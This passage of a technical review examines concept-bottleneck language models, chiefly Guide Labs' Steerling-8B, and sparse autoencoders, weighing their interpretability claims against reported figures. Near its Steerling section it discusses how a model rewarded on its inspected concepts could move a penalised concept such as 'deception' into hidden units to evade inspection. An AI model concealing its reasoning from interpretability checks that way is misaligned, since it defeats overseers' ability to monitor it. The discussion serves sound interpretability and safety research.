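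For text generation, the team added a concept layer to Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and used a much smaller concept vocabulary. The concepts were the categories in each data set, such as world, sport, business and technology for news stories. These few concepts can't determine the next word, so a layer of unnamed units runs alongside them. A linear step combines both groups into the logits.

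This design makes it easy for the unnamed units to carry information meant for the named ones. If they also encode that a story is about sport, the output may not depend on the "sport" unit, and changing that unit will do little. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues added a small linear classifier and trained it to identify the concept from the unnamed units. They trained the unnamed units to make the classifier assign equal probability to every concept. They discarded the classifier after training.

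To test the result, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Data set (number of concepts) | Steering success, with / without adversarial training | Perplexity, with / without adversarial training | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model |
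|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews (2) | 82% / 57% | 116 / 59 | 85 |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 95% / 69% | 13.0 / 12.4 | 6.6 |
| AG News (4) | 85% / 52% | 18.3 / 17.9 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries (14) | 76% / 21% | 37.6 / 35.1 | 41.5 |

The adversarial training made a large difference to steering, so concept information in the unnamed units had been weakening the named ones. It also raised perplexity on all four data sets, though only slightly on three. Sun and colleagues regard such differences as unimportant because text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of around 500. But the fluency of short texts is a weak test of capability, and these figures don't show how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

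The method has two gaps. First, the classifier is linear, so the unnamed units could still encode a concept in a form it can't detect. Second, the adversarial training removes concept information only from the unnamed units. Nothing stops the "sport" unit from carrying other information, since its value is a real number and it trains partly on predicting the next token. Successful steering doesn't rule this out, because a unit can push the text towards sport and still carry other information in its exact value. Guide Labs faced both problems with Steerling-8B, which has thousands of times as many named concepts, and added its own penalties against leakage.

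## Steerling-8B: a language model trained with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from scratch to predict text through named concepts and released its weights in February 2026. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Aya Ismail, one of the company's founders, had already worked on concept bottlenecks for generative models, including CB-pLM, a language model for proteins. In its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs describes such precursors as much smaller than Steerling-8B, with far fewer concepts.

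Guide Labs built the model, chose the tests and ran them. It also has a product to promote: in June 2026, it offered invited users a version tuned to follow instructions (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). Still, the company's technical report is fairly open about what went wrong in training, and most of the doubts below are based on the report's own numbers.

### What Atlas keeps of a text

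The model's named concepts come from Atlas, a list that Guide Labs distilled from 14 million distinct tags on 44 million chunks of text. For web pages, the tagging model filled in four fields: main topics, purpose, tone and minor details. A passage about the odds of finding a rare "shiny" Pokémon received tags such as "shiny-mechanics", "how-to", "informative" and "random-generation". Code and mathematics had their own fields, such as algorithmic structure or proof technique. All of these fields describe things a reader might notice about a passage. The procedure has no step for identifying quantities that a model might need to predict the next token, such as the number of characters since the last line break.

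Turning tags into about 33,000 concepts removed a lot of detail. In one of the company's illustrations, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" merge into a single entry, so the list no longer separates theory from practice. Another shows the coherence filter rejecting a cluster of tags that includes "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which have little in common but their spelling. The cluster isn't a concept, but rejecting it leaves "karrablast" (a Pokémon) and "kadare" (a novelist) without entries. About a fifth of the clusters failed the filter. Of the remaining entries, 38 percent fall under science, which reflects the training text.

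A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then learned to assign the concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text. The labels matched the text less well at each step. On a five-point scale for how clearly a tag or concept is present in a chunk, the original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the small model's labels 2.94. These scores came from Mistral-Small, which had also written the tags, judged the clusters and named the concepts. Its scores don't seem to be inflated, since people who rated samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

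In the human study, people judged that a concept's typical words formed a recognisable idea in 55 percent of responses. They agreed only moderately, and were unanimous about coherence for 53 percent of the concepts. Atlas names scored 0.22 points higher than names written by people where the words were least coherent, and more than 0.5 points higher elsewhere. This suggests the names describe real patterns, since a model that invented plausible names for anything should do equally well on noise. The sample included ten concepts from each of nine subject areas, so science was only a tenth of it.

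### An exact sum with a remainder

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it learns to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. At each position, its 32 layers produce a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer sits between the last of these layers and the output head.

Two small networks read h. One gives each of the 33,732 named concepts a value kᵢ between 0 and 1. The other gives a value uⱼ to each of 101,196 unnamed units, so there are three unnamed units for every named one. Each unit has a learned direction, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the concept layer computes

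k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ,  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ,  ε = h − k̂ − û

The residual term ε is what the two groups leave over, so h = k̂ + û + ε. Because the output head is linear, the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Named concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y). The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed units at each position, so a person can read the whole list. When someone asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the top concepts for the reply were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", and "Second-Person Address" came fifth.

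The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. It would be just as exact if the 33,000 learned directions were replaced with random ones. Guide Labs warns that an exact decomposition can still be "practically vacuous" if the residual accounts for most of the sum.

The concept layer therefore doesn't change the finished model's output unless someone edits a concept, since passing h straight to the output head would give the same logits. The layer does affect training, when dropout randomly sets parts of the residual to zero so that the model relies on it less. Strictly speaking, Steerling-8B doesn't have a concept bottleneck, since the head also receives the unnamed units and the residual.

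To save memory, Guide Labs built the directions of all the unnamed units from 256 shared ones. û therefore lies in a space of at most 256 dimensions, however many units are active, while the hidden state has 4,096.

### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with the same weight:

1. The language modelling loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens from the output of the concept layer.
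2. The concept loss compares the named units with the Atlas labels.
3. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed units to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the directions of the concepts in the labels. This keeps the residual small.
4. The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û, so that the unnamed units don't repeat what the named ones already carry.

The labels apply to whole chunks, but the units have a value at every token. Guide Labs bridges this by calculating the probability that a concept appears at least once:

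P(chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

where k_t is the concept's value at token t. A unit can satisfy a label by being strongly active at one word. It can also do so by being barely active everywhere, since a value of 0.02 at each of 150 tokens gives 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.95. The labels don't say which words express the concept, so they can't check the list of concepts for a single token. Guide Labs later added about 400 million tokens with labels on individual words, but used them only to train the model's response to steering.

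The small labelling model doesn't find every concept in a chunk, but the concept loss treats every missing label as a zero, as if the concept were absent. Steerling-8B's loss therefore goes up when it correctly detects irony that the labelling model overlooked.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2 percent. AUC is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. This is a good result, but software produced the training labels, and a high score on such labels shows that the model reproduces the software's labelling, including its mistakes.

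### Keeping the labels attached

The language modelling loss can pull a unit away from its label, because any extra information in the unit's value may help predict words. Guide Labs countered this with teacher forcing, which gives the output head the labelled concepts in place of the predicted ones. It did this all the time at first and half the time by the middle of pretraining. This is a compromise between the independent and joint bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues.

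In an ablation, Guide Labs trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one that kept teacher forcing at half and one that phased it out early. The two had about the same validation loss and about the same scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. To check the labels, Mistral-Small rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most fit the concept's name. The model that kept teacher forcing reached about 3.7, and the other stalled near 2.6.

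This is the clearest evidence from Steerling-8B that a language model can predict text well without accurate labels. With teacher forcing phased out, the model predicted text just as well, but its named directions fitted their names much worse. A developer who watched only the loss and the benchmarks wouldn't have noticed. The result also shows that the problem can be reduced with no visible loss of capability at this scale. The final model scored 3.77 even though Guide Labs phased out teacher forcing completely during a last stage of 150 billion tokens, so once formed, labels seem to last at least that long.

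A score of 3.77 lies between "partially" and "mostly" on the judge's scale. The rating can't detect leakage, because the judge's input shows which tokens a direction promotes but not which texts activate the unit or what the unit's exact value depends on.

### Removing the residual term

Another ablation removed the residual ε, so the output head received only k̂ + û. Validation loss rose and stayed higher, and HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with the residual. Guessing among the four possible endings gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its margin over chance.

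Some of the damage may come from the memory-saving measure rather than from requiring the model to work through concepts. The measure limited the unnamed units to 256 of the 2,304 dimensions in the test model's hidden states, so without a residual, the named concepts had to supply everything else. Guide Labs also tried unnamed units with unrestricted directions, but only in a model that kept its residual. Testing such units in a model without a residual would help to separate the two causes.

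Guide Labs had described such a design earlier in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), where each unnamed unit had its own direction and there was no residual term. The company trained left-to-right and diffusion models in three sizes, with and without the concept layer. It reported that the learning curves almost overlapped and called interpretability a "fixed tax". If the unnamed units could reach the whole hidden state, they could replace the residual, which would explain why the December models did well and the later test model didn't.

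Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to the release announcement, which makes the residual look less important again. This doesn't contradict the earlier test, because the two tests measure different things. The finished model had a residual during training, and dropout prepared it for losing parts of that residual. Multiple-choice benchmarks also depend only on how the model ranks a few answers, so they are less sensitive to the removal than ordinary text prediction is.

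In all of these versions, the output head can receive information that no named concept carries. The ablations don't include a model limited to its 33,000 named concepts. Such a model would directly test whether a chosen vocabulary can cover even the last step of a language model, and we can't predict the outcome from the results for Steerling-8B.

### The share that belongs to named concepts

Guide Labs reports coverage of 0.876, meaning the share of logit magnitude that comes from the concept layer's units rather than the residual. The release announcement put it at over 84 percent. Both figures combine named and unnamed units, and neither the technical report nor the text of the announcement gives the named share separately. Named concepts could therefore account for most of the reported coverage or very little of it.

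In one ablation, changing the directions available to the unnamed units changed the share, even though the named vocabulary was the same in both models. The share was about 0.90 with unrestricted directions and about 0.80 with the 256 shared directions. Guide Labs could settle the matter by reporting |k̂ · W_y| on its own, which it has probably already calculated. Deleting each group of units in turn and reporting the loss would be even better.

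Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) provides some evidence of what the named list misses. It labels the model's unnamed units by the tokens they promote most. One unit is for British spelling, and another is for "you" in six languages. Other units separate spelled-out numbers from digits, or respond to typing errors and broken Unicode characters. A distinction such as British spelling can determine the next word, but a list of topics does not include it.

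All of these have short names in plain English, but the procedure for building Atlas either didn't produce entries for them or produced entries in a form the model couldn't use. This supports the view that a fixed list fails mostly because nobody can anticipate what a model will need. However, Guide Labs shows only a selection of examples, so we can't infer from them how many of the 101,196 units have an equally clear meaning. Most named concepts score around 0.35 to 0.45 on the company's own coherence measure, which is calculated from the model's representations, and most unnamed ones score around 0.20 to 0.30. But a language model given each unit's top tokens and label rated both groups about equally crisp.

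Guide Labs also tried five unnamed units per named concept instead of three and found no benefit. The extra units had to share the same 256 directions, so they gave û no new dimensions. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had nothing more to represent.

### How large is the fixed offset?

Guide Labs bases its main claim about capability on a set of smaller models. It trained left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of these four kinds, it picked four compute budgets, trained four to six model sizes at each budget, and estimated the lowest loss that any size would reach. It then fitted a curve to how this loss falls with compute, and separately estimated the irreducible loss.

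| Kind of model | Exponent, without / with concepts | Irreducible loss, without / with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 / −0.070 | 1.857 / 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 / −0.072 | 2.658 / 1.942 |

Guide Labs describes the change as a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents, but such an offset makes the gap in loss vary with budget. Taken literally, the steeper exponents mean that models with concepts eventually do better than ordinary ones. If a left-to-right model with concepts were 4 percent worse at some budget, it would match the ordinary model at about 50 times that budget.

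Guide Labs doesn't claim this. The company says the curve looks steeper because the concept layer inflates the loss of the smallest models. The layer has the same 33,732 concepts in every model, so it makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone. This explanation is sensible, but it means the extra loss in the small runs combines a part that disappears with size and a part that may not, and the fits don't show how large the lasting part is.

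The irreducible losses have a similar problem. A concept layer doesn't make text more predictable, so models with and without one should have the same irreducible loss. In left-to-right models, the fitted values differ by 0.66 nats and their 90 percent intervals don't overlap. How the best model size scales with compute is uncertain too. With the concept layer, the fitted exponent rises from 0.528 to 0.621 in left-to-right models and falls from 0.632 to 0.503 in diffusion models. An appendix is inconsistent about the last figure, giving 0.503 in a table and 0.686 in the text.

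The simplest way to measure the penalty would be to compare the two versions' lowest losses at the same compute budget. Both versions have runs at 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and another pair of runs has nearly equal budgets of 1.0 and 1.1 × 10²⁰. Guide Labs plots these losses but doesn't state their values or the gap between them. For a left-to-right model with a loss of 2.8, which is typical of these runs, a "small, fixed" offset could be 0.05 nats, which would take about 1.3 times the compute to make up, 0.1 nats (about 1.8 times), or 0.2 nats (about 3.2 times).

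Steerling-8B's loss shows roughly how precise the fits are. The better of the two formulas, fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Guide Labs presents this as a success, and it is respectable for an extrapolation to about 250 times the compute of the largest test runs. But by the fitted exponent of −0.072, reaching the predicted loss would take about 1.8 times the compute, and more if part of the loss is irreducible. The concepts may not have caused the 0.11-nat gap, since the full run used a different mixture of data and had problems with its masking schedule. Still, a gap this large means that the extrapolation couldn't detect a lasting increase in loss of the same size from using concepts.

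### Benchmarks without a control

Guide Labs compares the finished model with six others of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The seven tests cover common sense, general knowledge, science and mathematics. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has an unusually large effect on the ranking, so the last column below leaves it out.

| Model | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
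|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of these models on average, which is roughly right. It beats the two weakest, but falls slightly behind both when GSM8K is excluded.

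Steerling-8B's GSM8K score comes largely from a late change in the training data. The model solved 14 percent of the problems after pretraining and 44 percent after a trial run on 10 billion tokens of a math-heavy mixture. Less than 1 percent of the training data can therefore change a benchmark score by 30 percentage points, far more than anyone expects from the concept layer.

The table therefore can't show how much the concept layer reduces performance. The models differ in their data and compute, and most of them generate text from left to right. Steerling-8B's pretraining was also less effective because its schedule masked too much of the text, up to 80 percent on average near the end. A fair test would need a second model with 8 billion parameters and the same training but no concept layer. The comparison does show that a model with this kind of layer can reach ordinary performance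 for its size and training budget.

### Whether larger models fit their concepts better

Guide Labs also reports that interpretability improves with compute. As models grew, they reproduced the concept labels more accurately and drew more of each logit from the concept layer. The directions of the named concepts fitted their names better, and the named and unnamed parts became less correlated. But compute explains only 50 to 73 percent of the variation between checkpoints. Steerling-8B fell a little short of the predictions for concept share (0.876 against a predicted 0.919) and for the fit of directions to names (3.77 against a predicted 3.87). Its named and unnamed parts were more independent than predicted.

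None of this measures whether the named concepts cover more of what a larger model computes. The vocabulary stays at 33,732 entries at every size. A larger model may detect those entries better but also use many more distinctions that aren't on the list. The concept share would still rise if the unnamed units handled those extra distinctions. The layer's relative overhead also shrinks so fast because the list is fixed. If larger models need larger vocabularies, the overhead will shrink less.

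The independence measure is based on covariance, so it detects only linear dependence. Guide Labs argues that this is the right choice because the output head is linear. That holds for the head's arithmetic, but a small nonlinear network produces the unnamed units, so they can depend on a named concept in ways that covariance misses. Editing the named concept would then leave a copy of its information in the unnamed units. The measure also averages over many tokens, so a rare concept adds little to it even if an unnamed unit duplicates that concept perfectly.

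The formula also doesn't correct for the size of the vectors. Halving both k̂ and û would reduce the score to a sixteenth without making them any more independent. This may partly explain why independence appeared to improve by a factor of 3 to 10 in the last phase of the small runs, when Guide Labs limited the number of active units. In Steerling-8B's own pretraining, the concept share rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but the named and unnamed parts became much more entangled in the final third.

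### Editing concepts

After pretraining, the model was not easy to steer, although an exact sum of contributions should make it so. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the hidden states from some layer onwards and had Mistral-Small score the resulting text from 0 to 2, once for how strongly it expressed the concept and once for quality. The harmonic mean of the two scores was 1.02, compared with 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. About a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, did not become active at any steering strength.

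This is because the formula covers only one step, from the concept layer to the logits. Steering a whole passage also depends on how the layers below respond to a change that never occurred in training. Guide Labs therefore trained the model to respond to such changes, using one loss that rewards activating the injected concept and another that rewards producing its typical words. This raised the combined score to 1.15, about the same score as prompting the earlier version.

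Suppressing a concept also affected unrelated tokens. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing lowered the logits of words like "ISBN" and "Penguin", as intended, but raised those of tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". This happened because a concept's direction raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it does the reverse. The concept's label describes only the tokens whose logits the direction raises. Guide Labs now subtracts only the direction's positive contributions to the logits.

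Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports the most practical result. On prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, the untuned model gave harmful replies 80 percent of the time. Suppressing the relevant concepts and steering towards a refusal reduced this to 29 percent, a lower rate than that of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model the company had fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

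The experiment shows that the units control the output. It gives less evidence that their labels are correct, because the refusal steering copies the whole pattern of activity that goes with "I cannot help with that", which would work just as well if every label were wrong. All the prompts came from harmful categories, so the test doesn't measure how often the same intervention would make the model refuse a harmless request.

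### Training on the explanation

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the method. It describes the concept layer as basically a sparse autoencoder that Guide Labs trained to match labels, and calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce reassuring signals while otherwise behaving as before. The post suggests that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

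Guide Labs answers that the concepts do have a causal effect, since the output head uses them directly and anyone can calculate what each one adds to a logit. The company is right on this narrow point. It also points out that a sparse autoencoder normally learns without labels from a finished model, whereas these units were trained with the rest of the network.

But a unit that affects the output can still have a misleading label. Guide Labs acknowledges this, giving the example of a unit called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The formula would still correctly predict the effect of editing that unit, even though the label describes it incompletely.

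Whether training on labels encourages concealment depends on what the training rewards. Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards the model for recognising what a text is about, even when the subject is harmful. Nothing in pretraining penalises the model for activating a concept such as "deception", so pretraining doesn't encourage it to hide that concept outside its named units. The concealment objection is therefore fairly weak against Steerling-8B as Guide Labs has described it.

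It would be much stronger against Guide Labs' suggestion that later training could reward a model for which concepts it uses to reach a decision, as well as for what it writes. A model could then get the reward by moving a penalised concept into its unnamed units or residual term, and the independence loss would detect this only if the copy were linear.

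## Sparse autoencoders as bottlenecks: units found first and named afterwards

Sparse autoencoders reverse the order used for Steerling-8B: researchers find the units first and name them afterwards. They train the autoencoder without labels on the hidden states of a finished model, so they don't have to guess in advance which distinctions the model needs. The model's weights don't change, so the model isn't trained on its own explanation.

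### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

The autoencoder is a small network with two steps. Gao and colleagues write them as

z = TopK(W_enc (h − b)),  ĥ = W_dec z + b

where h is the hidden state and b is a learned offset. The encoder W_enc has one row for each unit in the dictionary, and multiplying that row with the hidden state gives the unit a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction for each unit. It multiplies the direction of each active unit by the unit's score and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all these numbers to bring ĥ as close as possible to h.

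*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of dictionaries from the team behind the Qwen models. Each hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers. The dictionary for each layer has about 65,000 units, of which 50 or 100 are active at a token.

Another, older way to keep most units inactive is to penalise the sum of their scores, but this also shrinks the scores of units that should be strongly active. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead uses JumpReLU for Google's Gemma 3 models. This rule gives each unit its own threshold and sets the unit's score to zero below it, leaving higher scores unchanged, so the number of active units can vary from token to token.

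Without a limit on how many units can be active at once, a dictionary with more units than the hidden state has numbers could copy the hidden state. Researchers hope that the units learned under this limit will match the features the model computes with. But training rewards only short, accurate descriptions of the hidden state, so the units may differ from those features.

To turn the dictionary into a bottleneck, researchers replace h with ĥ at every token, a step called splicing. Later layers then receive only what comes from the active units, and the error, h − ĥ, is lost. Adding the error back recovers the original model exactly, but makes the error a side channel like Steerling-8B's residual term. The dictionary must also cover the whole hidden state. If it covers only the output of a single attention step, the rest of the hidden state reaches later layers unchanged.

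### What splicing costs

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. With the autoencoder spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also found that larger language models need more units to reach the same reconstruction error, and that the error falls more slowly in these models as units are added.

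In the same year, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million were still in use at the end of training. Some London boroughs had no unit of their own, although the model could list the boroughs when asked. The rarer something was in the text, the larger the dictionary had to be to have a unit for it.

More recently, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reported added losses of 0.08 to 0.24 nats in nine smaller, openly available models. For a model with a normal loss of 2.2, making up for these losses would take roughly 1.8 to 5.6 times the compute, ignoring irreducible loss. These factors are lower than the factor of ten for GPT-4 but only loosely comparable with it, because the models are much weaker than GPT-4 and the dictionaries were small, with four units for every number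 in the hidden state and 64 units active at a time.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries for Qwen3-8B mostly recover about 97 to 99 percent of the loss. As with GPT-4, a model run through a dictionary with so high a score may still perform only as well as one trained with much less compute. Enlarging the dictionary also helps less and less. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. Going from 768 units to 98,304 raised the loss recovered from 91.5 to 98.0 percent, but the last doubling added only 0.2 points.

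Missing information accounts for only part of the added loss. The later layers never trained on reconstructions, so small distortions may degrade their output even when the reconstruction keeps all the information they use. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) tested a remedy that takes little compute. For the last 25 million training tokens, he also trained the dictionary to keep the spliced model's predictions close to the original model's. This closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in loss.

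*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead leaves the dictionary unchanged and adapts the model to it with small changes to the weights. Karvonen found that such changes helped about as much as the other remedy, but that combining the two added little, so both seem to correct the same easily fixed error. At least half of the gap remained, and some scores on other tests of dictionary quality rose while others fell.

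The added loss also depends on the layer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Splicing added little loss in the first two layers, much more in the next three, and then gradually less towards the end. Allowing more active units reduced the added loss but barely changed the variance explained, so variance explained is a poor guide to how well the model will predict.

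They found attention outputs harder to replace than whole hidden states, whereas McDougall and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 3. Each of these figures is for a single dictionary. Describing a whole computation would require a dictionary at every layer, and the errors would probably accumulate.

### Dark matter

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a hidden state that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of it larger dictionaries could remove. They used openly available dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted the best linear map from the hidden state h to the error h − ĥ. The map predicted 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. If the errors were random, it would have predicted almost nothing.

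The part of the error that a linear map can predict shrank as dictionaries grew, which makes sense if it contains features that smaller dictionaries have not learned. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active units was held fixed. Engels and colleagues then trained separate autoencoders on the two parts. The part that a linear map could not predict was harder to reconstruct and produced units that were harder to interpret. It also accounted for a proportional share of the added loss, so it isn't dispensable noise.

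A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for GPT-4 points the same way. Even an infinitely large dictionary with k active units would leave a share of the variance unexplained, equal to

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

This comes to about 20 percent for 32 active units and 18 percent for 128. The full formula gives about 23 percent for a dictionary of 16 million units with 128 active, so a larger dictionary could remove only about 5 of those 23 points.

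Dark matter reflects the limits of the method as well as any limit on what people can name. A dictionary represents activations as a sum of separate directions, and some features don't have that shape. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, lies on a curve, even though it is an easy concept for people to understand.

The usual score can also make dark matter look far smaller than it is. In many models, a few tokens have hidden states with enormous values, known as massive activations. These can make nearly all the variance lie along one direction, which a dictionary easily rebuilds. If w is the share of variance along that direction, Delisle and Tan show that

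share unexplained outside it ≈ share unexplained overall / (1 − w)

The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, dictionaries missed 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside that direction. Removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary and restoring it afterwards reduced the missing share by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 percent in the others.

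### Is there one right dictionary?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would be canonical, meaning a unique, complete list of indivisible units. A well-known problem is feature splitting, where a unit in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower units in a larger one. In one case, a unit for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into separate units for letters, digits and encoded text.

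Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only split the units of smaller ones or also add new ones. They inserted units from one GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Units that closely resembled an existing unit usually increased the error, because the reconstruction then contained the same information twice. Units without a close match usually reduced it. One of these responded to "make sure", which the smaller dictionary had no unit for. The smaller dictionary's errors therefore came partly from missing units, not only from coarse ones.

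But larger dictionaries can be worse at separating concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six units, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square with two active units, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary with nine units, one for each combination, can do it with one, "blue square". Because the sparsity rule penalises active units, training can produce the nine combinations instead of the six simpler parts.

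To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 units. The second had 2,304 units and used about four for each direction. It split the unit for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the matching unit out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

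The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so many units are not just sums of simpler ones. The experiments covered only GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and did not include very large dictionaries. They still show that a dictionary's size affects which concepts researchers appear to find with it, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

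### The same data, different units

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and changing the seed can change the resulting units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 units on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B. Only 30 percent of the units recurred when they changed the seed. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up hidden states but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

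The instability would matter less if it affected only unimportant units. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable units carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable units had little effect individually, and many responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them still covered the same few dimensions in each run, but each run divided those dimensions differently.

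Delisle and Tan seem to have found the opposite. In their models with the strongest massive activations, around 47 of the 50 units whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random. They counted two units as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

The cause was the dominant direction. A dictionary can rebuild it with one unit that points along it, or with several that point partly sideways. For instance, (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0), because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise large scores, so training doesn't favour the single unit, and each run produces a different combination. When one unit is removed, the sideways parts of the others no longer cancel, which does a lot of damage and makes the removed unit look important.

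When they removed the dominant direction before training, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 units recurred across runs, so the two studies no longer conflict. But only 44 to 68 percent of the whole dictionary recurred. A chosen vocabulary avoids part of this problem because its list of concepts stays the same in every run. Stability doesn't show that units are correct, since every run could learn "blue square" for the same bad reason.

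### Random dictionaries that pass the tests

Even a stable unit with a plausible name may reflect the test more than the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true components they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each "hidden state". The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones, so the setup favoured them.

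When all the true features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

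For real hidden states, where nobody knows the true features, they trained dictionaries with some weights frozen or constrained. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. A third kept the encoder random, so chance determined what each unit responded to, except for a learned threshold. The results below are for dictionaries of 73,728 units, with 160 active on average, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

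| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one unit | Probe on five units | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probe columns give the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a property such as sentiment or profession from the best one or five units. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test is meant to change one fact without changing others. For example, it copies unit values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

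Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries. The trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across layers and models, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on the one-unit probe and 20 of 30 on editing. In the table, the five-unit probe beats guessing by 0.35 with the trained dictionary and by 0.22 with the decoder near its random start.

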